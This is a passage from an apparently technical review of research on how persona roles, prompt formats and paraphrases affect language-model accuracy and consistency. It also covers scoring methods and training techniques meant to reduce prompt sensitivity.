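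The division between the two kinds of task is also flexible. Hu and colleagues list logical reasoning among the abilities from pretraining and use this to explain the loss in mathematics, but they attribute the gain in the reasoning category to its structured format, which they count as a product of tuning. If they always take a gain to mean that the task depends on tuning and a loss to mean that it depends on pretraining, no result can contradict their claim. They did not measure the proposed interference inside a network. They also did not test base models, which would have shown whether tuning changes the effect of a role.

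The results from the two reasoning models seem to be better evidence that a role can only strengthen behaviour that training has left in place. Their extra training included no safety data, and they refused almost nothing, with or without a role. But the test cut off every response after 256 tokens, so the models may still have been thinking and never reached a refusal.

The refusal figures for the other models are easier to accept, though they may not need a special theory. The long safety monitor role tells the model to assess risks and keep firm boundaries, so it instructs the model to refuse harmful requests as well as describing a character. On the 79 JailbreakBench prompts, the increase was 14 refusals. The tests contained only harmful requests, so they could not show whether the model also began to refuse harmless ones.

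PRISM is a training method that Hu and colleagues built to keep the benefits of roles without the losses. A model writes its own questions and answers each one with and without an expert role. It then compares the two answers twice, swapping their order, and the role's answer counts as better only if it wins both times. Hu and colleagues train a small add-on to the network to reproduce the winning role answers without the role in the prompt, along with a gate that controls when the add-on is active.

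With PRISM, Qwen2.5-7B's mean rating rose from 7.56 to 7.76 and its MMLU score stayed at 71.7%. The gate used the add-on for about 6% of MMLU questions and 73% to 78% of the safety prompts. This is some of the best evidence that roles suit certain tasks more than others, because the gate was not given the task type. However, the gate learned from the model's own judgements and was right only 68.8% of the time.

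### Expert roles and accuracy

Studies with more roles and larger models find less effect on accuracy, in either direction. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tried 162 roles on 2,410 MMLU questions, using nine tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The roles included 112 occupations and relationships such as mother and friend. No role significantly improved accuracy over using none. Most made no significant difference, some lowered accuracy, and no role significantly changed the accuracy of two of the Qwen2.5 models.

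Matching the role to the subject improved accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points on average, though the lawyer role did better on legal questions than the doctor role. Familiar wording didn't explain the differences between roles either. Lower prompt perplexity correlated with higher accuracy in FLAN-T5 and Mistral, but with lower accuracy in Llama and Qwen.

Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy rose a great deal when they chose the best role for each question after seeing the results. But with 162 attempts at a question, some will probably be right by luck, as with the pass@k scores in the debate about reinforcement learning. When they trained classifiers to choose a role in advance, most did only slightly better than picking one at random, and on Qwen they did worse than random.

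In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues at the Wharton School (2025) tested six commercial models from OpenAI and Google on harder questions. They used 198 questions from GPQA Diamond and 300 from MMLU-Pro, a more difficult version of MMLU with ten options per question, and asked each one 25 times under each prompt. On GPQA Diamond, no expert role reliably improved any model's performance, even when the expertise matched the question.

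On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models gained nothing significant from expert roles, and there were nine significant losses. Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, improved with all five expert roles, by 8.9 points with the engineering expert. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closely related model, showed no such gain. The usual system prompt for GPQA already described the model as a very intelligent assistant, so the baseline included a role of sorts and the expert roles may have had less to add.

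Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, are more positive about expert roles. They tested nine tuned models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 27 tasks in knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The role helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. The clearest gains came from roles written for each question, such as an expert in elastic collisions for a problem about two carts. With moderately specific roles of this kind, Llama 3.1 70B improved on 37% of tasks.

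However, these roles can give away part of the answer. Naming elastic collisions tells the model which area of physics to use. For questions where a passage contradicts well-known facts, one sample role was an expert in applying information from text "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which tells the model how to answer correctly. A fairer test would give the same hint without the role.

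The same study found that irrelevant details can matter more than expertise. When the researchers gave models a name or a favourite colour, accuracy dropped by almost 30 points in the worst case. That figure is based on the worst of twelve names or six colours on each task, so it exaggerates what a typical user would see, but names and colours also lowered accuracy on average. By comparison, each extra level of education in the role added 0.7 points, each level of specialization 0.8 and each step closer to the right subject 0.2. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant details helped only the largest ones, with at least 70 billion parameters.

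Some newer work still reports gains. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) combines an expert role with a request to think step by step, and finds that results usually get worse when the word "expert" is removed or replaced with "top" or "amateur". This sensitivity to a single word is a reason to test a role before relying on it. *Cognitive Enhancement* (2026) reports that changing the language of a role prompt can change results significantly, and that English and Chinese are not always best, even for models trained on huge amounts of both.

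In all four larger comparisons, a generic expert role was not a dependable way to get more correct answers, although providers have often recommended such roles. The comparisons differ in how much harm the roles did. The largest losses were in the PRISM study, which used small models and scored the probabilities of answer letters. Basil and colleagues and Luz de Araujo and colleagues scored models' written answers, and expert roles usually made no significant difference. This fits the prediction that an expert role adds little to a tuned model. That explanation remains untested, because all four studies used tuned models without giving the same roles to the corresponding base models.

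### Roles that imply ignorance

The theory also predicts that a role can hurt performance, and the results for low-knowledge roles partly support this. Basil and colleagues tried a layperson, a young child who "sometimes mixes things up" and a toddler who believes the moon is made of cheese. On GPQA Diamond, all three lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, and the toddler also lowered GPT-4o's. In one unexpected exception, the young child raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 points.

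Giving a model the role of an expert in the wrong subject can cause a similar problem. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had a role outside the question's subject, it refused to answer in about 42% of trials, usually saying it lacked the expertise. It could often have answered these questions, much as Claude Haiku 3.5 could work out the square root of 27.

A low-knowledge role doesn't always lower a model's accuracy. In *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026) gave three small reasoning models 1,568 multiple-choice exam questions, from elementary school to A-level, and six roles, from kindergartener to university teacher. With a simple role description, the models often sounded like the character, but their accuracy hardly changed. Qwen3.5-4B scored 91.6% without a role and an average of 91.5% with one. On questions too advanced for the role, the three models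 still answered 81% to 90% correctly.

Stronger instructions worked on some models. When Sarapat and colleagues told the models to reply "idk" to anything beyond the role's ability, accuracy on the advanced questions fell from 84% to 37% in Gemma 4 E4B and from 90% to 43% in Qwen3.5-4B, but barely changed in OLMo 3 7B. OLMo's accuracy on these questions fell substantially, to 25%, only when the researchers combined explicit limits with a prefilled opening that restated the role. This combination also reduced its accuracy on questions the character should have been able to answer, from 88% to 51%.

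The wording of the prompts may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Basil and colleagues described the child and toddler in ways that encourage mistakes, while Sarapat and colleagues' simplest prompts only named the role. It is also harder for a character to claim ignorance on a multiple-choice question than on the open question about a square root. Written reasoning alone can't explain the difference, because o4-mini also reasons before it answers and still did worse. A role seems to lower accuracy most when the model treats it as an instruction to answer wrongly or decline to answer, and models differ in how readily they do so.

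### Depth, clarity and exact instructions

Roles change the style of an answer more reliably than its accuracy. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. They compared no role, a general expert role and two ways of choosing among 38 detailed roles. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities, with no information about which prompt had produced it.

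The average ratings were almost identical, at 4.39 without a role and 4.38 with the better method of choosing one. But with the chosen role, the rating for expert depth rose from 3.64 to 3.92, while clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy hardly changed (4.05 against 4.01). Answers with a detailed role were longer and often had more caveats and specialist terms.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the question. When users wanted advice, for example about chest pain, the chosen role scored slightly higher overall (4.40 against 4.38). When they wanted an explanation, for example of how raising interest rates reduces inflation, the plain prompt scored higher (4.44 against 4.32). These differences are small, and they come from one answering model and one judge, on questions written for the study. Xiao and colleagues also warn that the judge may give higher scores to professional language,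 which could inflate the gain in depth.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, tested newer models on requests taken from real conversations in which users had assigned a role. They wrote two versions of each request, one with the role and one without, and added the same exact requirements to both, such as a fixed number of sentences or a particular closing phrase. A judge model scored the quality of the answers, and a program checked the requirements. The table shows the change that the role produced, in percentage points, for five of the eight models:

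| Model | Expert depth | Complete, usable procedure | Exact requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −28.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | −20.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −17.0 |

The gain in depth agrees with Xiao and colleagues' result, and it remained after Ji and colleagues controlled for answer length. They also had three people score 100 pairs of answers, and the human scores correlated with the judge's at 0.70 to 0.77. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is an exception to the gain, perhaps because its default answers already had the depth a role would otherwise add.

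Roles also led most of the models to make a slightly larger number of specific claims without support, such as statistics and names of institutions. This seems to happen because the answers are longer, since the effect disappeared after adjusting for length.

The loss on exact requirements is more serious. It appeared in all eight models and did not depend on length or on a judge's taste. It also counts against the rule proposed by Hu and colleagues, that roles help with whatever tuning taught. Following precise instructions is one of the main things tuning teaches, and the response-tuning experiments showed that models learn it better from pairs of requests and responses. Yet roles made models worse at it, even recent, much larger ones. A narrower rule could still hold, in which roles strengthen the tuned behaviour that suits the character and weaken the behaviour that competes with it.

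A role may be worth including in a request for open-ended advice, but it is risky when a program has to read the output or the answer must meet a strict format. It is also unclear whether the role is needed to get the extra depth, because neither Xiao and colleagues nor Ji and colleagues compared it with a plain instruction to answer in specialist detail, which might give the same benefit.

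## Measurements across many models: how much format still matters after tuning

Many studies keep the request the same and change only its punctuation, layout or wording, without adding anything to the prompt as a role description does. Ideally a model would score the same on every version, but the reported effects range from almost nothing to more than 70 percentage points. The studies also differ in which models they test and how they measure and score them.

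### Three measures of prompt sensitivity

The spread is a model's accuracy with its best format minus its accuracy with its worst. It is easy to interpret, but it depends only on the two extreme results and tends to grow as researchers try more formats. The standard deviation across phrasings uses all the results and measures how far a typical phrasing falls from the average.

Both measures start from average accuracy on a whole test, so they can miss changes on single questions. In this invented example, a model answers ten questions with two prompts:

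| Questions | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Right | Right |
| 5 to 7 | Right | Wrong |
| 8 to 10 | Wrong | Right |

If two prompts each get seven of ten questions right, the spread and standard deviation of their accuracy are both zero, even when their results differ on six of the questions. Measures of variation on single examples can detect these differences by counting the disagreements or by comparing the worst and best result on each question. In this case, taking the worst result on each question gives 40% accuracy and taking the best gives 100%, a gap of 60 points.

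A company that runs one prompt on thousands of documents may care only about the average, while someone asking a single question has more reason to care about variation on single examples.

### Early findings on formats and paraphrases

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied formatting details that shouldn't matter, such as capital letters, spaces, separators and the numbering of answer options. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five worked examples per prompt. The median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, but the gap exceeded 70 points on several tasks and reached 76 on LLaMA-2-13B.

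The 76-point figure comes from a base model, but tuned models were also sensitive to format. Falcon-7B-Instruct had a considerable spread, and so did GPT-3.5, whose median spread was 6.4 points and maximum was 56. Sclar and colleagues searched 320 formats for GPT-3.5, which makes a large spread easier to find, so its median isn't directly comparable with the 7.5 points for the open models.

The choice of format could also change which model looked better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points with one format, the other model led by at least 2 points with another format about 14% of the time.

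Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested how the wording of an instruction affects performance. They had GPT-3.5 write paraphrases, checked them by hand, and collected about 6.5 million results from 20 models on 39 tasks. On one task, a version of T0 ranked first of 11 models with one instruction and ninth with a paraphrase of it. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the average performance of one Flan-T5 model by 28% and raised that of a larger one by 46%.

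These examples are extreme. Mizrahi and colleagues tested each instruction on only 100 questions per task, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. Chance therefore accounts for part of the gap between the most different pair among more than a hundred paraphrases, but not all of it, since the choice of instruction made a statistically significant difference on 21 of the 25 tasks in their main analysis. All 16 models in that analysis were tuned, so the study shows that tuned models can be sensitive to how an instruction is phrased, but not whether tuning made them more or less sensitive.

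### Does tuning make a model less sensitive?

The broadest comparison of base and tuned models suggests that tuning reduces sensitivity to prompt format. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 open models, including 14 pairs of a base model and its tuned version. The five templates differed only in small details, such as "Answers:" or "ANSWERS::". On ARC, a set of school science questions, almost every tuned model was less sensitive than its base model. The result also held on MMLU and, with paraphrased instructions, on open-ended requests.

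Qin and colleagues didn't measure sensitivity by accuracy. They measured "interactions", the effects that groups of words have together. In "He is a green hand", for example, "green" and "hand" jointly suggest a beginner. In the simplest case, the interaction between words a and b is:

I(a, b) = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(none)

Here v is the log-odds of a correct answer when the model sees only the words in brackets and the rest are masked. For each important interaction, Qin and colleagues divided the change between two templates by the interaction's average size under the two. The result is 0 if nothing changes, 0.67 if the interaction doubles and 2 if its sign reverses. Average scores ran from 1.27 for the tuned Qwen2.5-72B to 1.75 for the base version of Mistral-7B, so by this measure interactions changed substantially between templates even in the most stable model.

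Much of this instability doesn't change the model's answer. Even when a model gave the same answer with both templates, 60% to 80% of its important interactions reversed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. Models with lower scores tended to give the same answer more often, but a fall in the score doesn't measure how much accuracy depends on the format.

Larger models also had lower sensitivity scores, and adding one worked example lowered the score of every model Qin and colleagues tried. Some of a base model's sensitivity may therefore come from prompts that don't make the task clear. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) supports this. Minimal prompts often did no better than random guessing, and worked examples reduced the variation most, especially in tuned models.

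Other evidence suggests that instruction tuning does not reliably reduce sensitivity to format. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that tuning raises average performance but leaves sensitivity largely intact. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) compares base and tuned models while changing the labels on answer options. Tuning raised mean accuracy in nine of ten comparisons but narrowed the range of accuracy across label formats in only five.

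*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) measures prompt sensitivity with an index from *POSIX* (2024), which covers spelling errors, rewording and format changes that keep the user's intent. With the usual training loss, tuned models were often more sensitive than their base models. Llama 3 8B became more sensitive with every tuning dataset tested.

Differences in tuning could explain part of this disagreement. Qin and colleagues tested finished chat models from large developers, while the loss study tuned base models on public datasets such as Tülu 2 and LIMA. The finished models had probably been trained on a much wider range of prompts.

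A low starting accuracy can also hide sensitivity. Suppose a base model is guessing and scores 25% with every label format, so its spread is zero. If tuning raises its accuracy to 50% with one format and 70% with another, the spread grows to 20 points even though both scores improved. This could be why *The Atomic Instruction Gap* found higher accuracy far more often than a narrower spread.

### When a model gets more training on one task

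In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) measured the same models before and after further training on a single task. The models were already instruction-tuned, so the study does not measure the effect of instruction tuning itself.

The task was to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Choi trained each model on 10,000 query-passage pairs with one fixed instruction, then tested it with ten paraphrases that had not appeared in this training. One training instruction was short, and another had a detailed definition of relevance. The table gives the standard deviation of a ranking score that runs from 0 to 1:

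| Model | Before training | After training with the short instruction | After training with the detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.019 |

Training made the two smaller models much less sensitive, whichever instruction Choi used. The largest model was not very sensitive before training, and neither of its two trained versions showed a statistically reliable change on its own. The difference between the two versions was reliable, though, and appeared in all three training runs.

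Judging by its individual scores, the 8B model may have become more specialized after training with the detailed instruction. Its score rose with eight of the ten paraphrases but fell from 0.702 to 0.690 with a one-line instruction that asked whether the passage answered the query. That drop is small enough to be chance. Gemma-2-9B showed a weaker version of the same pattern and Mistral-7B didn't show it at all, so model size alone can't predict the effect.

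The average score improved in all of these Qwen3 runs, including the one where the standard deviation rose. A developer who checks only the average could miss that a model has become more dependent on wording.

### The 45-point gap in a tuned model

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, found much larger effects in seven tuned models. They had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each request in a varied set of user requests, then corrected the paraphrases by hand. A judge model compared each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. Llama-2-70B-chat had a win rate of 9.4% with the worst wordings and 54.9% with the best.

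But Cao and colleagues picked the worst and best wording separately for each request and then averaged the results, as in the invented example, so the gap isn't between two prompts. Suppose a model had a 70% chance of success on every request, whatever the wording, and each attempt were independent. With eleven wordings, it would succeed with all of them on 2% of requests and with at least one on almost 100%. The gap would be about 98 points even though no wording was better than another. The 45-point figure therefore can't be compared with the 76 points in Sclar and colleagues' study, where one format beat another across a whole task.

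The measure is still useful for someone who sends a request only once, because it shows how much the result could vary. Bad wordings were also hard to spot in advance, because the worst wordings for one model were rarely the worst for others, and a prompt's perplexity did not reliably predict how well it would work.

Cao and colleagues did not find that larger models were less sensitive, whereas Qin and colleagues and Choi did. In Cao and colleagues' tests, the standard deviation rose from 13.3 points in Llama-2-7B-chat to 15.6 in the 70B version. A floor effect may also contribute, since the 7B model won only 20% of comparisons on average and had less room to do worse. These results don't contradict the finding that tuning reduces sensitivity, because Cao and colleagues tested no base models.

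### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt format comes from crude scoring. They tested seven tuned models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. When they scored Gemma 2 9B on ARC-Challenge by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

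The ranking of the four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between rankings under different templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92 on this test. But a judge model isn't always necessary. For mathematics problems, rule-based scoring that recognized equivalent expressions was about as stable as the judge.

This objection applies to much of the earlier evidence. Mizrahi and colleagues required exact matches on many tasks. Sclar and colleagues compared option probabilities for their main results. They also scored written outputs and found even larger spreads, but they required each output to begin with the expected answer, which is just as strict. Cao and colleagues used a judge, so strict matching can't explain their results.

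Better scoring doesn't remove all the variation. Hua and colleagues had people check answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, using one model per benchmark and all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all wrong. On the other 27%, correctness changed with the template, and this figure rose to 48% on GPQA Diamond. The models always output the most probable next token, so random sampling did not cause these changes.

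Gemma 2 9B showed the pattern from the invented table on ARC-Challenge. Its average accuracy barely changed across templates, but the template affected whether it answered correctly on 14% of the sampled questions. Hua and colleagues treat their results as evidence that models are robust, which is reasonable for benchmark scores but less reassuring for someone asking a single question.

A lenient judge can also hide failures that matter in practice. If a program needs a single letter and gets a paragraph, the task has failed even if the paragraph contains the right answer. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) therefore measures changes in both accuracy and the share of answers that software can read. Across 140,000 outputs from four tuned models, differences in that share accounted for much of the difference in accuracy between formats. The missing answer boxes in the earlier chat-template experiments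 had a similar effect.

Choi trained Qwen3-8B to judge product search results and scored it in two ways. When the model wrote its answers, the standard deviation rose after training from 1.2 points to 1.4 or 1.7, depending on the training instruction. When Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two possible labels, the standard deviation fell from 1.4 points to 1.2 or stayed at 1.4. Unreadable answers weren't the cause, because the model gave a valid label 99.8% of the time. The changes are too small to establish a direction, but they show that whether training appears to help can depend on the scoring method.

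### Why prompts with the same meaning give different probabilities

A model's probabilities can change with the template even when its answer doesn't. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for the cause inside 11 small models with up to 4 billion parameters. They compared the models' internal representations of prompts with the same meaning, using this approximation:

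|Δ log p| ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖Δh‖

The left side is the change in the log-probability of the correct next token. On the right, Δh is the difference between the two internal representations, and g is the gradient, which measures how strongly the log-probability responds to small changes in the representation. If the right side is close to zero, the two prompts must give almost the same probability to that token.

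The language models that Liu and Chu tested moved prompts with the same meaning further apart, whereas an image classifier they trained for comparison tended to bring pictures of the same class closer together in its earlier stages. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. Typing errors moved the representations most, followed by stray spaces or punctuation, and then paraphrases.

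A large limit on the right side allows a big change in probability but doesn't require one. The approximation is most accurate for small distances, and 70 is not obviously small. Liu and Chu's experiment gives better support, because forcing the two representations to match at one layer consistently reduced sensitivity.

They also found that in most of the models, the template explained more of the variation in the next token's raw score than the question did. The template doesn't necessarily matter more for accuracy, though, because it can raise the scores of all four answer options by the same large amount without changing the model's choice.

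### Results for recent commercial models

Recent commercial models are still sensitive to prompt changes, though the size of the effect depends heavily on the type of change. *Brittlebench* (2026) finds that commercial frontier models are about as susceptible as open ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, the measured effect was 6.5 for word-level changes but only about 0.4 for paraphrases. Liu and Chu likewise found, in far smaller models, that typing errors have a larger effect than paraphrases.

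In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested how format interacts with task size, using Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open Qwen models. In the first experiment, each model wrote a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules. Eliav presented the rules as plain text, prose, a table, or Markdown (a simple markup for headings and lists).

The number of rules mattered far more than their format. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of its essays when there were 10 rules, in 24% when there were 40 and in none when there were 80. In 28 of 30 comparisons, the share of rules followed differed by less than 2.5 percentage points between Markdown and plain text. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception when the rules were written as prose. With 40 rules, the share it followed was 18 percentage points lower for prose than for plain text, and its replies often contained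 fragments of what looked like hidden rule-checking instead of an essay.

The position of the rules often mattered more than their format. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini's by 8.7.

In the second experiment, the models answered questions about an invented world described in a long document. Up to a nominal length of 64,000 tokens, every model recalled 98% to 100% of the facts in every format. Differences appeared in longer documents:

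| Model and nominal document length | Markdown (%) | Plain text (%) | Prose (%) | Table (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 128,000 tokens | 81.7 | 38.3 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512,000 tokens | 66.7 | 86.7 | 66.7 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 512,000 tokens | 100.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 | 95.0 |

Plain text was by far the worst format for Haiku and the best for Sonnet. Each result comes from only 20 questions, asked three times, so small differences mean little. Plain text used fewer tokens than Markdown, about 374,000 against 471,000 in the longest version, which may have helped Sonnet. Length can't explain Haiku's poor result with plain text, since that was the shortest format.

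Some of the difference came from models declining to answer. Three quarters of Sonnet's wrong answers with the longest Markdown document were statements that it didn't have enough information. These results give little reason to worry about which of the four formats to use for short documents. When a document is near a model's limit, testing several formats on that model is better than following a general rule. Neither study included the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

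### The missing training data

A base model and its tuned version share the same pretraining, so comparing them can show the effect of post-training as a whole, but not which stage was responsible. Qin and colleagues credit supervised fine-tuning with reducing sensitivity, but many of the chat models they tested had also been through preference training or reinforcement learning.

A tuned model could look more robust than it is when tested on familiar questions. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* raises the possibility that some tuned models had trained on the test data. A model trained on many ARC questions in the usual layout may still perform well when that layout changes slightly, but less well on a new task.

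These surveys also don't measure how often each format appears in a model's training data, so they can't show whether the formats that work best are the ones the model saw most often. For most of the models, nobody outside the developer could count this. The OLMo models in Qin and colleagues' survey are an exception, because their developers publish the training data. Choi controlled the instruction used in training, but only in a short final stage added to models whose earlier training data are largely unknown.

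## Training experiments that make the prompt matter less

Researchers can learn what makes a model more or less sensitive to format by changing one thing about its training and testing the result. Some experiments teach a model that many phrasings mean the same task. In the Bayesian account, this makes different cues point to the same kind of text. Other experiments build the effect of one particular prompt into the weights, which in the same account changes the prior so that the model no longer needs the cue.

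### From matching formats to varying them

FLAN and T0, instruction-tuned models from 2021, were trained on handwritten templates. Writing templates by hand is slow, so later projects used language models instead. In 2022, Self-Instruct used a model to write new instructions and their answers, which widened the range of tasks. Other projects made the wording more varied by using a model to paraphrase the instructions for existing tasks.

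When developers merged these collections, they also mixed their formats. Liang, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Format Consistency for Instruction Tuning*, asked whether this did harm. They trained a T5 model on a collection whose prompts fully define each task and include a worked example. They then tested it on prompts from four other collections, some of which contain little more than a keyword such as "Summarize:". The model's answers exactly matched the reference 4.6% of the time with those prompts unchanged, and 36.3% of the time after GPT-3.5 rewrote them in the training format.

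Most of that jump didn't depend on careful rewording, since a simple rule that put each prompt into the training layout, added examples and left missing fields blank reached 34.3%. Making the training data uniform helped even less. When Liang and colleagues combined the main collection with a second one and converted the second to the same format, exact matches rose only from 38.2% to 38.7%. The gain was larger, from 28.3% to 30.7%, when they trained on 20 tasks from each collection.

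Matching the training format also requires knowing what it was, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge. Most users don't know it, which is a good reason to train on varied phrasings instead.

### When phrasings push a model in opposite directions

In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Frederic Sadrieh compares several ways of training models to depend less on the prompt. Sadrieh trained the base versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B on 48 datasets, each with several human-written templates, and tested them on 11 datasets with new kinds of task.

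The thesis first asks whether some phrasings are simply bad or whether the best phrasing depends on the question. The measure is:

interaction share = 1 − (spread between whole-test averages) / (average gap on single questions)

In the previous section's invented two-prompt example, the spread was zero and the average gap on single questions was 60 points, so the interaction share would be 100%. The share averaged 54% across Sadrieh's models and datasets. It was only 15% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test where a few templates did badly on almost every question, and above 70% on two other tests. A model that guesses would also score close to 100%, so high values need some caution. Still, choosing a better template for the whole task would leave about half of the variation on single questions.

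Sadrieh then looked for a cause in the training process. Each phrasing of an example produces its own gradient, the direction and amount by which to change each weight in the network. Ordinary training averages these gradients. In Llama 3.2 1B, the gradients from at least two phrasings had opposite directions for 57% of the weights, and averaging reduced the gradients' size by about a fifth.

The invented numbers below show the problem for two phrasings, along with the remedy that Sadrieh adapted from methods for merging separately trained models:

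| Weight | Push from phrasing A | Push from phrasing B | Ordinary average | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.8 | −0.6 | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| Second | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

On the first weight, the two pushes nearly cancel. Merging averages only the pushes in the direction with the larger total, so it keeps phrasing A's push and discards phrasing B's. The pushes on the second weight don't conflict, so merging gives their ordinary average. Before this step, one version of the method (Prompt-TIES) drops the smallest 20% of each phrasing's pushes, and the other (Prompt-DARE) drops 20% at random and scales up the rest.

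The 57% figure makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because a weight counts as conflicted even if only one phrasing's gradient points in a different direction from the rest. With five phrasings and random directions, about 94% of weights would be conflicted. The phrasings therefore agreed much more than chance would predict, and their gradients pointed in broadly similar directions overall.

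### Higher scores or steadier answers

Sadrieh compared merging with three existing kinds of method. The simplest is to shuffle many phrasings into the training data and leave the loss alone. A consistency loss adds a penalty when two phrasings of the same example give different output probabilities, p and q:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

Here m is the average of p and q, and the penalty is zero when p and q are identical. A contrastive loss instead moves the model's internal representations of two phrasings of the same example closer together, and those of different examples farther apart.

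The table gives results for the two small models, whose weights Sadrieh trained in full. The score, out of 100, measures how much written answers overlap with the reference. The variance measures how much the result on a single question changes between phrasings, on a scale where a perfect answer counts as 1. The variance covers only questions the model could answer with at least one phrasing.

| Training method | Llama 3.2 1B, score | Llama 3.2 1B, variance | Qwen3-0.6B, score | Qwen3-0.6B, variance |
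|---|---|---|---|---|
| One phrasing (average of three runs) | 48.2 | 0.128 | 51.7 | 0.136 |
| Many phrasings, shuffled | 52.2 | 0.114 | 54.8 | 0.124 |
| Consistency loss | 52.1 | 0.124 | 51.1 | 0.143 |
| Contrastive loss | 51.0 | 0.119 | 54.5 | 0.130 |
| Merging, smallest pushes dropped | 50.0 | 0.067 | 54.1 | 0.056 |
| Merging, random pushes dropped | 48.1 | 0.063 | 54.0 | 0.056 |

Varied data raised the score most, and merging improved consistency most. Merging scored less than a point below shuffling on Qwen3-0.6B, but 2 to 4 points below it on Llama 3.2 1B. Halving the variance reduced the typical swing, measured by the standard deviation, by only about a quarter to a third, because variance is a squared quantity.

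A more consistent model isn't necessarily more accurate. Sadrieh examined six questions on which the shuffled version of Llama 3.2 1B was especially erratic. After merging, the model gave the same answer to every phrasing of four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong.

The gain also depends on how answers are scored. When Sadrieh compared the probabilities of the answer options instead of scoring written answers, the better merging method lowered the variance only from 0.165 to 0.151 on Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.064 to 0.063 on Qwen3-0.6B. The main result still matters because written answers are closer to how people use these models, but merging seems to have had much less effect on which option a model gave the highest probability.

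Merging lost its advantage on the two 8B models. Sadrieh trained these with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Sadrieh suggests that LoRA updates from different phrasings can't be combined weight by weight. Because only the large models used LoRA, the experiment can't separate its effect from that of size. Size still mattered a great deal, and every version of the 8B models had a variance below 0.04, lower than the best result on either small model.

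Training on more phrasings generally helped, though each addition helped less. Picking one good phrasing in advance was unreliable. On Qwen3-8B, the average score ranged from 50.1 to 58.5 depending on which single phrasing Sadrieh used in training. The small models' best phrasings matched on only about 30% of datasets.

### Why the extra losses did not carry over

The consistency loss gave Llama 3.1 8B its lowest variance (0.022, compared with 0.031 for shuffled phrasings), but it did poorly on both Qwen models. Sadrieh traced the problem to new tasks. The Llama models trained with this loss gave very similar probabilities for different phrasings of unseen examples from the training tasks. This advantage disappeared on new tasks with new phrasings, so the models had not learned to ignore wording in general.

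The contrastive loss also moved the representations of different phrasings of the same example closer together at the end of the correct answer, where it is applied. But this was the wrong place, because the model has to begin its own answer at the end of the prompt, where the loss had little or no such effect.

Sadrieh therefore moved the loss to the end of the prompt and retrained the two small models. The representations separated as intended, but Llama 3.2 1B lost 0.4 points and Qwen3-0.6B lost 4.4, and neither became steadier. Across the other methods, better-organised representations at that point had tended to go with higher scores, but training the models to produce them directly didn't raise scores.

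Even with the methods that worked, the gap between the best and worst phrasing was still 34% to 57% of a model's average score.

### The same question in four formats

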